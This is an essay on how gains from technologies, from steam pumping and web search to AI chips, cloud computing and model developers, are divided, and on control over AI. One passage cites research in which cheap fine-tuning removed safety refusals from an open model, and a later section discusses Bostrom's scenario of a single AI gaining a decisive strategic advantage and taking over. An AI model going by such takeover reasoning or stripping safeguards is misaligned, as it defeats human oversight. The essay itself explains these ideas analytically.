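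The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes Google's learning from use as a "flywheel", because better results attracted more users, who brought more data and advertising money. Google sustained this by paying Apple, Android phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. The payments came to $26 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024). That was about 17 per cent of the $149 billion that its search business brought in during 2021, so the companies that controlled distribution received a sizeable part of the money.

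Users pay nothing for a search, so the monopoly's cost fell first on advertisers. The US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes Judge Mehta's finding that Google had profitably raised the price of text advertisements well above the competitive level. This is unusually good evidence of a rent, because the court examined internal documents and heard both sides' economists.

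Critics of the ruling doubt that defaults matter so much. Geoffrey Manne of the International Center for Law and Economics, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly*, pointed out that Google has an 80 per cent share even on Windows computers, where Bing is the default. Most Windows users evidently prefer Google enough to switch to it. But Google's quality depends partly on data from the phones and browsers where it had bought the default, so its share on Windows doesn't show how it would have done without those deals. It would also be hard to explain why Google spent $26 billion a year on defaults if they had little effect.

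### What Google must do now

Mehta's final judgment, entered in December 2025, still allows Google to pay for defaults. Each agreement must end after a year, and the partner must be free to choose Google for one device or search box and a rival for another. Google may not require partners to take Search, Chrome or its AI assistant, Gemini, in order to get its app store or any other program. The limits on distribution last six years, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*.

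Google must license some of its index and user data to qualified competitors and supply them with some search results and advertisements. To qualify, a competitor must show every year that it meets data security standards, does not endanger national security and has a credible plan to compete with Google. Mehta rejected the sale of Chrome and compulsory screens on which users choose a search engine. He also rejected a complete ban on payments because he thought it would harm the companies that receive them.

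The yearly limit should help only if a rival can outbid Google. Suppose a default setting brings in a billion searches a year, and Google earns $30 per thousand searches while Bing earns $15. The setting is worth $30 million a year to Google and $15 million to Microsoft, so Google can win it every year by offering slightly more than $15 million, and keep almost $15 million. This changes if a rival earns more from each search. The shared data may help it do so, but measured returns to search data suggest that the effect will be modest.

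State governments therefore still want the payments banned. They argue that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (filing quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In July 2026, the Justice Department and the states asked the appeals court to make Mehta reconsider (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). Google argues in its own appeal that it won its default agreements through competition on the merits.

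Most of the data sharing has been slow to start. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend it during the appeal because it was still months away, MLex (2026) reported. He also ordered the government to give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. Google has since objected that the details the enforcers propose go further than the judgment, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. In October the appeals court had not scheduled a hearing, although both sides had asked for one to be held as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

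Rivals may get Google's search data sooner in Europe. Binding European Union rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival engines and with AI chatbots that search the web, Southern reported in July (2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Licences start in January 2027. The search company DuckDuckGo complains that licensees must pass outside audits while nobody outside Google checks the cost figures Google reports (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

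The American judgment also covers AI. Google argued that it has no market power in AI assistants and should be free to tie Gemini to Maps or YouTube. Mehta refused because he did not want Google to repeat with Gemini what it had done with Search. But he limited the order to AI products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide range of topics, so an agent that only files expense claims would probably fall outside it.

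Chatbots may not follow the same path as search. Advertisers pay for search, so users have little reason to compare engines. Many chatbot users pay for a subscription, and most of the keen ones use more than one assistant. But a chatbot that stores information about its user is harder to leave than a search engine that treats each question separately.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Steam pumping | Electricity | Personal computers | Web search |
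|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Low for the designer | High: stations and wires | High for chips and operating systems, low for assembly | High: index and servers |
| Exclusive input | Watt's patent, until 1800 | The right to serve a territory | Windows and Intel's designs | Users' searches and clicks |
| Learning from use | Large, and published from 1811 | Small | Moderate | Large, and private |
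| Ease of copying | Easy once legal | Easy | Easy for the machine, hard for two parts | Easy for the method, hard for the results |
| Adoption cost | High: a new engine and building | High: a new factory layout | High, especially for large firms | Almost none |
| Channel | Direct contracts | The wires | PC makers and shops | Default settings |
| Largest gains | Mine investors and landowners, after 1800 | Users | Users, Microsoft and Intel | Users, Google and the owners of defaults |

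When most of a product became standard and many firms could make it, profit moved to whatever was still scarce. In Cornwall that was the ore, and with the PC it was the processor and the operating system. On the web, which had open standards, it was users' habits and defaults. Open standards therefore spread the gains widely only when no other important part of the product has a single owner. Cheap, interchangeable AI models would be good for customers but could be even better for whoever owns the chips or the interface through which people use the models.

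Electricity only partly fits the pattern of scarcity leading to large rents. The wires were scarce, which gave their owners the chance to charge more, but regulators limited their prices and factories could generate their own power.

Many people expect learning from use to favour the leader in AI agents. Steam engines and search engines both improved this way, because people recorded what worked in practice, but the two cases differed in who could read the records. Cornwall's records appeared in a monthly journal, so every mine improved, whereas Google's stayed inside Google. The American and European data-sharing rules are an attempt to change that for search.

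The difficulty of adopting a technology seems to have had more effect on when users gained than on whether they did. Web search required no reorganisation and helped people from the first day. Electricity and computers took decades to bring users much benefit, and steam took longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004) found that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. During such delays, suppliers can earn or lose a great deal before most users benefit much.

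### Why four famous cases prove little

People remember these technologies because they changed the economy or made somebody very rich, so they are not a fair sample. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), in *Economic Transformations*, list 24 general-purpose technologies, and four of them can't represent the rest. Azoulay and colleagues mention other industries, from typesetting to disk drives, in which a few firms often dominated despite rapid improvement and wide use. Their list is also skewed, because an industry with hundreds of small suppliers and no famous winner is less likely to appear on it.

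Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of six properties. Even if each property could only be high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations. Search had high fixed costs, private data, strong learning and a controlled channel all at once, so its history doesn't show which of them mattered most. The Google trial came closer to separating them because it had evidence from inside the company, but the judge still listed four barriers together and did not have to rank them.

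Who appears to have captured the gains also depends on when one judges. Somebody writing in 1795 would have said that the inventor of the steam engine keeps the profit, and somebody writing in 1930 would have named the holding companies as the winners in electricity. Economists first named IBM as the winner in PCs, and later Microsoft.

Law is the largest omission from the six properties. They account for it only through ease of copying, but in these cases it also determined who could own a network, how much a supplier could charge and which contracts a leading company could sign. If Parliament had let Watt's patent lapse in the early 1780s, Hornblower could have sold his engine, and Boulton and Watt would have earned much less from the same invention. Anyone who makes forecasts about AI from costs and data alone is assuming that courts and legislatures will leave things as they are, but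 they did not do so for long in any of these four industries.

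## Where AI revenue and profit have gone so far

The accounts of AI companies show who has earned money so far, though they may be as poor a guide to the eventual winners as Boulton and Watt's would have been in 1795. Chip and memory makers have made enormous profits. Cloud companies have made good profits but spent heavily on new data centres. Model developers' sales have grown fast, but they have made little or no profit.

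### Profits at each layer

The simplest measure for comparing these companies is *operating margin*, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of 67 per cent. SK hynix, a South Korean company that makes the fast memory AI chips need, had a margin of 80 per cent (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia, Apple and others, had a margin of 58.7 per cent (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*).

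| Company | Main business | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip design | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix | Memory | $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic | Models | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI (first quarter) | Models | $5.7 billion | −$7.0 billion | −122% |

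SK hynix and TSMC also supply phones and ordinary computers, so not all of their profit comes from AI. The OpenAI figures come from a report by The Information and, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, may not be comparable with Anthropic's. In the same quarter, Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion.

Cloud companies come between these two groups. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon received $46 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Microsoft's Azure brings in about $33 billion a quarter, and Google Cloud's sales doubled in a year. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud had an operating margin of about 35 per cent and Google's about 24 per cent. Amazon's cloud has since raised the whole company's operating profit, but building data centres is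 using up the company's cash (Hsiao, 2026, *Amazon's cloud acceleration lifts profitability as AI spending absorbs cash*).

A cloud company that buys a $38 billion data centre pays for it upfront but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use it, so its profit differs from its cash flow. Nvidia, which sells chips for data centres, counts all the revenue from its chips immediately. Its data-centre revenue in one quarter was more than six times Anthropic's total revenue. Much of Nvidia's profit therefore comes from spending based on what cloud companies and investors expect AI users to pay later, and those users may not pay it.

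Hardly any of the profit from analytics appears in the table. When a better prediction model chooses more effective advertisements, Meta reports the gain as advertising revenue. Meta's operating margin was 42 per cent in 2024, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that came from its models and how much from owning Facebook and Instagram.

### Reading Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That shows strong demand, but a company can have large sales and earn no economic rent.

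Two developers may count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model's output and the cloud company keeps $20. One developer might record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while another might record only $80 of revenue. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the gap between Anthropic's advertised sales rate and its audited revenue would be the most discussed line in the accounts.

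Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million includes $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, in line with SemiAnalysis's forecast of more than $1 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted margin of 15 per cent, or about $2.5 billion, also leaves out the shares it gives to staff. Leaving them out makes the business look better than it is, because a company that stopped giving shares would have to pay its staff more cash.

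The costs also include research on models that Anthropic has not sold yet. Accountants treat this research as an expense, but it is closer to an investment, so a developer can earn a lot from its current models and still report a loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic profitable, partly because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. He also notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

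If a normal return on the $10 billion that Anthropic has used is 10 per cent a year, its first $1 billion of annual profit is not rent. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026, so its reported accounts show no rent yet. They might show some if its research were counted as an investment.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is much less informative. About $21.9 billion of it came from financial contracts, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more, and Anthropic must record the increase as a loss.

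Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Half of the total is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside the total. Anthropic's suppliers expect to receive this money, but their profit depends on what the computing costs them to provide.

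As Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the commitments are also a risk for Anthropic because its customers can leave at any time. Customers have contracted to pay it only $13.8 billion in future. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. At that rate, the $70 billion bill leaves $10 billion a year for staff and everything else, and if sales fell 15 per cent, they would not cover even the bill. However, Anthropic has more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments to fall back on.

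Investors evidently expect large profits later. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, briefly raising its value above $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) calculated that this price required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. Share prices are forecasts of rents, and Nordhaus's figures for internet companies in 2000 show that such forecasts can be badly wrong.

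### How $100 divides among the layers

If the law firm in the earlier example pays $100 for its subscription to the contract-drafting program, this example assumes that the program's maker keeps $50 and pays the other $50 to Anthropic for the model. That 50 per cent share falls between the figures in *The State of AI 2025*, by Bessemer Venture Partners, which found that the fastest-growing AI start-ups kept about 25 per cent of their revenue after the direct costs of the service, and steadier ones about 60 per cent.

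Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, so $29 of a $50 payment goes to a cloud company. At Amazon's 2025 margin of 35 per cent, the cloud company makes a profit of $10 and has $19 in costs, and the example assumes that $12 of those costs pays for Nvidia chips. Nvidia's *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, is 74.8 per cent, so it pays $3 of the $12 to its own suppliers.

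| Layer | Receives | Pays to the next layer | Keeps | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $100 | $50 (assumed) | $50 | unknown |
| Anthropic | $50 | $29 | $21 | −$2 |
| Cloud company | $29 | $12 (assumed) | $17 | $10 (at Amazon's 2025 margin) |
| Nvidia | $12 | $3 | $9 | $8 |
| Chip and memory factories | $3 | | $3 | $2 |

Each layer pays for wages, rent, power and research out of the money it keeps, and the rest is profit. The application maker keeps the most, but many application makers spend it all on staff and on winning customers. The cloud company, Nvidia and the factories together receive only $29, but about $20 of that is profit.

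The cloud company's share is the least certain. The Information reported in 2025 that Oracle kept about 14 cents of each dollar it earned from renting out Nvidia chips. At that margin, the cloud company's profit would be at most $4, and more of the $29 would go to chips and power. Anthropic also rents chips that Google designed, and when it does, Nvidia's $8 goes mostly to Google and its chip partner, Broadcom. The $29 includes computing for research, so drafting a contract costs less than the table implies.

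Application makers can bargain with model developers because they can change models. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells a contract-review program, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product.

### Prices and market shares since 2024

In 2024 Korinek and Vipra described a market in which prices barely covered running costs, while Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large sellers to dominate. Both forecasts have been partly right.

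The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of about nineteenfold a year.

The price of the best models has fallen much less. In March 2024 Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus. Sacra's late 2026 price list shows Fable 5.1, a far better model, at $10 and $50. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but heavier use added about $6 billion.

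The accounts also show that Anthropic's prices are well above the cost of computing. After subtracting all its computing costs, including those for research, Anthropic had 42 per cent of its revenue left in the third quarter and 52 per cent in the second. PitchBook had estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter, which now looks too low unless other costs, such as cloud companies' commissions, were large. Prices have therefore been close to cost for models that many developers can match, but not for the best ones.

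Market shares support the forecast that there would be a few large sellers, but the leader has changed. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* and estimated how businesses divide their spending on language models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
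| Google | 7% | 21% |

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,690 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The index hardly changed even though OpenAI lost almost half its share, so a leader can lose ground in a market that stays concentrated. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, but Anthropic's 2026 revenue makes its lead among business customers believable. In the separate consumer market, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each have about a billion users.

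Estimates of how much people use open-weight models vary widely. Menlo put their share of business use at 11 per cent in 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that they handled about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter. If open-weight models handle a third of the tokens and cost 90 per cent less, they receive only about 5 per cent of the spending:

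(1/3 × 0.1) ÷ (1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 1) = 0.048

Heavy use can therefore produce only a small share of revenue, with most of the gains going to customers and the owners of the hardware. This may help explain why Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports the purchase.

### What users gain

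We can't tell from AI suppliers' profits what share of the gains they take, because company accounts leave out what users gain. A $10 billion rent, for example, would be half of the total if users gained $10 billion after paying for the service, but 2 per cent if they gained $490 billion. Losses are also ambiguous, since competition may be passing all the gains to users, or suppliers may be spending heavily to win a monopoly later.

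Economists therefore try to measure users' gains directly. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked a sample of Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million adult users, this gives roughly $97 billion for 2024. The main suppliers' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion. Even if all of it had been profit, suppliers would have kept about 7 per cent of the total gains. That happens to match Nordhaus's first-year share for innovators, though he measured something different.

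The $97 billion estimate is probably too high in one respect, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In 2019 Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers used a similar method and found that the median American wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. But the $97 billion estimate leaves out the gains to businesses, which now provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and it predates most use of agents.

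Suppliers may be getting better at charging for what users gain. A flat subscription costs the same for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and someone who uses it all day for work. Anthropic now has plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, and usage charges brought in 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 11,900 large customers paid $26.1 billion over the past year, an average of $2.2 million each, while about 40 million smaller ones paid an average of about $230. Charging by use lets a supplier collect more from those who benefit most. But the supplier still can't charge more than its rivals, so competition decides how much of the gain customers keep.

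### A shortage or a lasting position

If a product's supply can't grow quickly, its sellers can charge far above cost until new factories open. Economists call this extra income a *quasi-rent*, because competition eventually removes it. Whether the hardware companies' profits will last depends on how much of them is quasi-rent. Comparing their operating margins with those of 2021, before the AI boom, is a rough test.

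| Company | Operating margin in 2021 | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 41% | 59% |
| Nvidia | 37% | 67% |
| SK hynix | 29% | 80% |

TSMC's position looks the most likely to last. It was already very profitable, and a rival would need many years and tens of billions of dollars to match its most advanced factories. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the latest quarter's slip in gross margin to the start of shipments of chips made by a new process, so the slip doesn't suggest that customers are gaining power over TSMC.

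SK hynix's profits look the most like a quasi-rent. Memory makers have a long history of booms followed by losses, and SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, thinks this pattern is giving way, for now, to a business of long contracts and limited supply. The company has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years. These agreements cover more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028, and include deposits and an agreed price range. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports from a call with investors that customers want more than twice as much as the company can supply.

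SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, because new factories take years to build and advanced memory uses more manufacturing capacity per chip. The shortage may end sooner, since sellers often believe a boom will outlast earlier ones and high prices encourage every memory maker to add capacity. SK hynix itself plans to invest much more in 2027. But at its current rate of profit, four more years of shortage would bring it about $1 trillion, so even a temporary shortage could move a very large sum from AI users to one supplier.

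Nvidia is harder to judge. Its gross margin was about 75 per cent in late 2024 and is the same now, although its quarterly sales have more than tripled. If the margin came only from a shortage, so much more supply might have reduced it, but demand rose just as fast. Nvidia expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent next quarter. More than half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. Nvidia has raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. This reserves scarce factory capacity that rivals might have used, but Nvidia would still have to pay if demand for its chips fell.

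Model developers are currently paying for the shortage of computing capacity. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three large cloud companies as short of capacity. If Anthropic paid a 50 per cent premium for its $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract. Anthropic would then have had an operating profit of about $1.1 billion instead of a loss, so the shortage would have moved about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue to the owners of the chips.

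Computing may become cheaper, as SK hynix's finance chief said that cloud companies had secured more than twice as much electric power as a year earlier. Cheaper computing would help developers only if they could keep their prices up, and they are already under pressure. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent in a period when, according to Mowshowitz, it struggled against OpenAI because its models were relatively weaker. Its existing customers still spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, which suggests that it was winning less new work rather than losing existing work.

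Some developers are also moving into the layers that earn more. Anthropic is building its own dedicated infrastructure, and it and SpaceX have entered the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic has agreed to buy $895 billion of computing, and these long commitments protect it if computing stays scarce. If the shortage ends and prices fall by a third, a rival that signs its contracts later could buy the same computing for about $600 billion, while Anthropic would still pay the full amount unless its contracts let its prices fall too.

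## From market share to control

A firm has control over its customers if it can withhold or change its product while they have no quick replacement. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, yet it decides what tens of millions of people may do with Claude. SK hynix kept 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit but has no say in what any model does. Competition can remove a firm's profit without removing its control. Two developers with equally good models may cut their prices to cost, but each still sets the rules for its own users, who can't avoid a rule by switching if both developers have it.

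A hypothetical hospital pays 50 cents for each of the 1,000 insurance claims its agent handles every day. If the supplier withdraws the agent and the hospital needs 30 days to replace it, processing 30,000 claims by hand at $20 each costs the hospital $600,000, while the supplier loses only $15,000 in fees. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a supplier could put on a customer. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely most heavily on agents, so an interruption would hurt them most.

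Conversely, the owner of a scarce input can profit without gaining control if it sells to anyone who pays. Cornish landowners took a share of the ore but did not decide how engineers built the pumps. A chipmaker is in a similar position until a shortage lets it choose which customers to supply, which gives it some control.

### Access that the owner can withdraw

A developer that hosts its own model can restrict it, withdraw it, or correct a dangerous fault everywhere at once. It loses these powers over any copy of the weights that people download. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it to comply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most refusals from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

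Most users of Kimi K3 will depend on a hosting company even though the model can be downloaded, because just holding its 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, at half a byte each, takes 18 chips with the H100's 80 gigabytes. A hosting company can cut users off, but other companies can host the same weights, so those users could switch hosts and keep using the model.

A shop or a bank can also block an agent even if it runs on downloaded weights, which is why Sharp and colleagues describe software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers.

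In September 2026, Google offered Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users, while everyone else could use Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 53 on an index of general ability, level with GPT-6 Astra, and Flash scored 41. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access programme called Fairwind among the safeguards.

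Google therefore decided which of its customers could work with a model that scored 12 points higher than its public one. But few people lost access to that level of capability, because OpenAI was selling a model with the same score. A restriction by one firm matters much more when no rival has an equivalent model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also pressure a model's owner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company out of its contracts.

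Anthropic challenged this in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

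Anthropic did not want the military alone to decide how to use Claude, and the military did not want to depend on a supplier that could change the model or limit its use. If the military had been running Claude from downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no practical way to enforce its conditions.

Both sides could hold out because neither had a monopoly. The Pentagon had other suppliers, since in July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That $200 million is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A smaller developer with one large government customer would have found it much harder to refuse.

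### Whether one project could pull far ahead

The older argument about control concerns a much larger advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, which he called a *decisive strategic advantage*. His answer depends on how quickly the leader improves compared with how quickly its methods spread.

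In one of his examples, the second project is six months behind the first. The leader takes nine months to get from roughly human ability to the *crossover*, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. It then takes three more months to become far more capable than any human. The leader finishes in month 12, before its rival reaches the crossover in month 15. With a lag of two months, the rival would reach the crossover in month 11, while the leader was still in the final stage. The lag therefore matters only relative to the length of the final stage. If that stage took ten years, several projects would go through it together.

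Bostrom's argument depends on how easy copying is. He looked at past races for strategic technologies and found that the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. During those four years the United States did not try to take over the world, but Bostrom thinks an AI might lack the doubts and aversion to risk that restrain human leaders.

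The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated the same question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a few large insights into how to design a mind. He pointed out that human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, yet humans can do far more. He inferred that a fairly small change in design can bring an enormous gain, and that an AI improving its own design would get better at making the next improvement. A small team with the right insight could keep it secret and overtake everyone.

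Hanson thought intelligence comes mostly from many useful pieces of knowledge and technique, each worth a little. No single team can produce them all, so teams would buy them from one another, as firms buy parts. He also noted that farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster without letting one town or company take it over.

Yudkowsky and Hanson tested their theories against AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general design could replace a large store of human knowledge. Hanson replied that a board game is an unusually narrow task with clear rules.

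Progress since then fits neither theory completely. The transformer was a large, general insight of the kind Yudkowsky expected, but Google published it. Many later gains have come from small improvements to data, graders and training methods, as Hanson expected, and several firms sell practice tasks to all the leading laboratories. But Hanson's theory depends on improvements being tradable, and laboratories keep many of their best methods to themselves. Neither man gave fixed costs a central role, yet the high cost of training and experiments, rather than any single insight, now limits the number of leaders.

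### AI that speeds up AI research

All six properties could matter less if AI did much of the work of improving AI. A laboratory's best model would then help to build the next one, and a short lead could become a large one. Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect this to cause a "fast takeoff", according to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), an essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, who doubts it.

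A simple calculation shows the effect. A follower repeats everything the leader does exactly four months later. At a constant pace of progress, it is always four months of progress behind. Now let the leader's pace double every six months:

| Months since the speed-up began | Leader's pace | Gap, in months of progress at the original pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 12.8 |
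| 24 | 16 | 51 |

The lag is four months in every row, but the gap grows because the leader achieves more in its latest four months than in any earlier four. After two years, the follower is behind by an amount of progress that would once have taken more than four years. That would give firms that want the best model more reason to pay for it, and governments more reason to worry about who owns it.

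The follower could do better than this if it could buy the leader's model and use it for its own research. But a leader can use a new model internally before selling it. The newsletter The Rundown AI argued in September that this early use, together with a large budget for running the model, could add to the leading laboratories' advantage. The follower could also do worse, since it may lack the computing power to run as many AI researchers as the leader.

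Progress can't keep accelerating like this if some other input runs short. An agent may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run on chips for days. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, a laboratory that doubled its labour but not its chips would get only about 1.4 times as much done.

### What the laboratories have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October they completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring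 training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone. Even if agents could do 46 per cent of all research work instantly, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real speed-up should be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and some of the agents' work needs checking.

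OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or 30 per cent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff does as well as a full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate comes from a hypothetical question, though, and a laboratory's progress also depends on chips.

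According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

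A few weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work needed to keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu was also describing recent releases in an interview, while the report was a risk assessment that had to define what it measured.

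Outsiders disagree about what the figures imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with forecasts based on METR's time horizons, for tasks that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave September's best model a horizon of 26.7 hours. The actual horizons were only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, so the extrapolated figure was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

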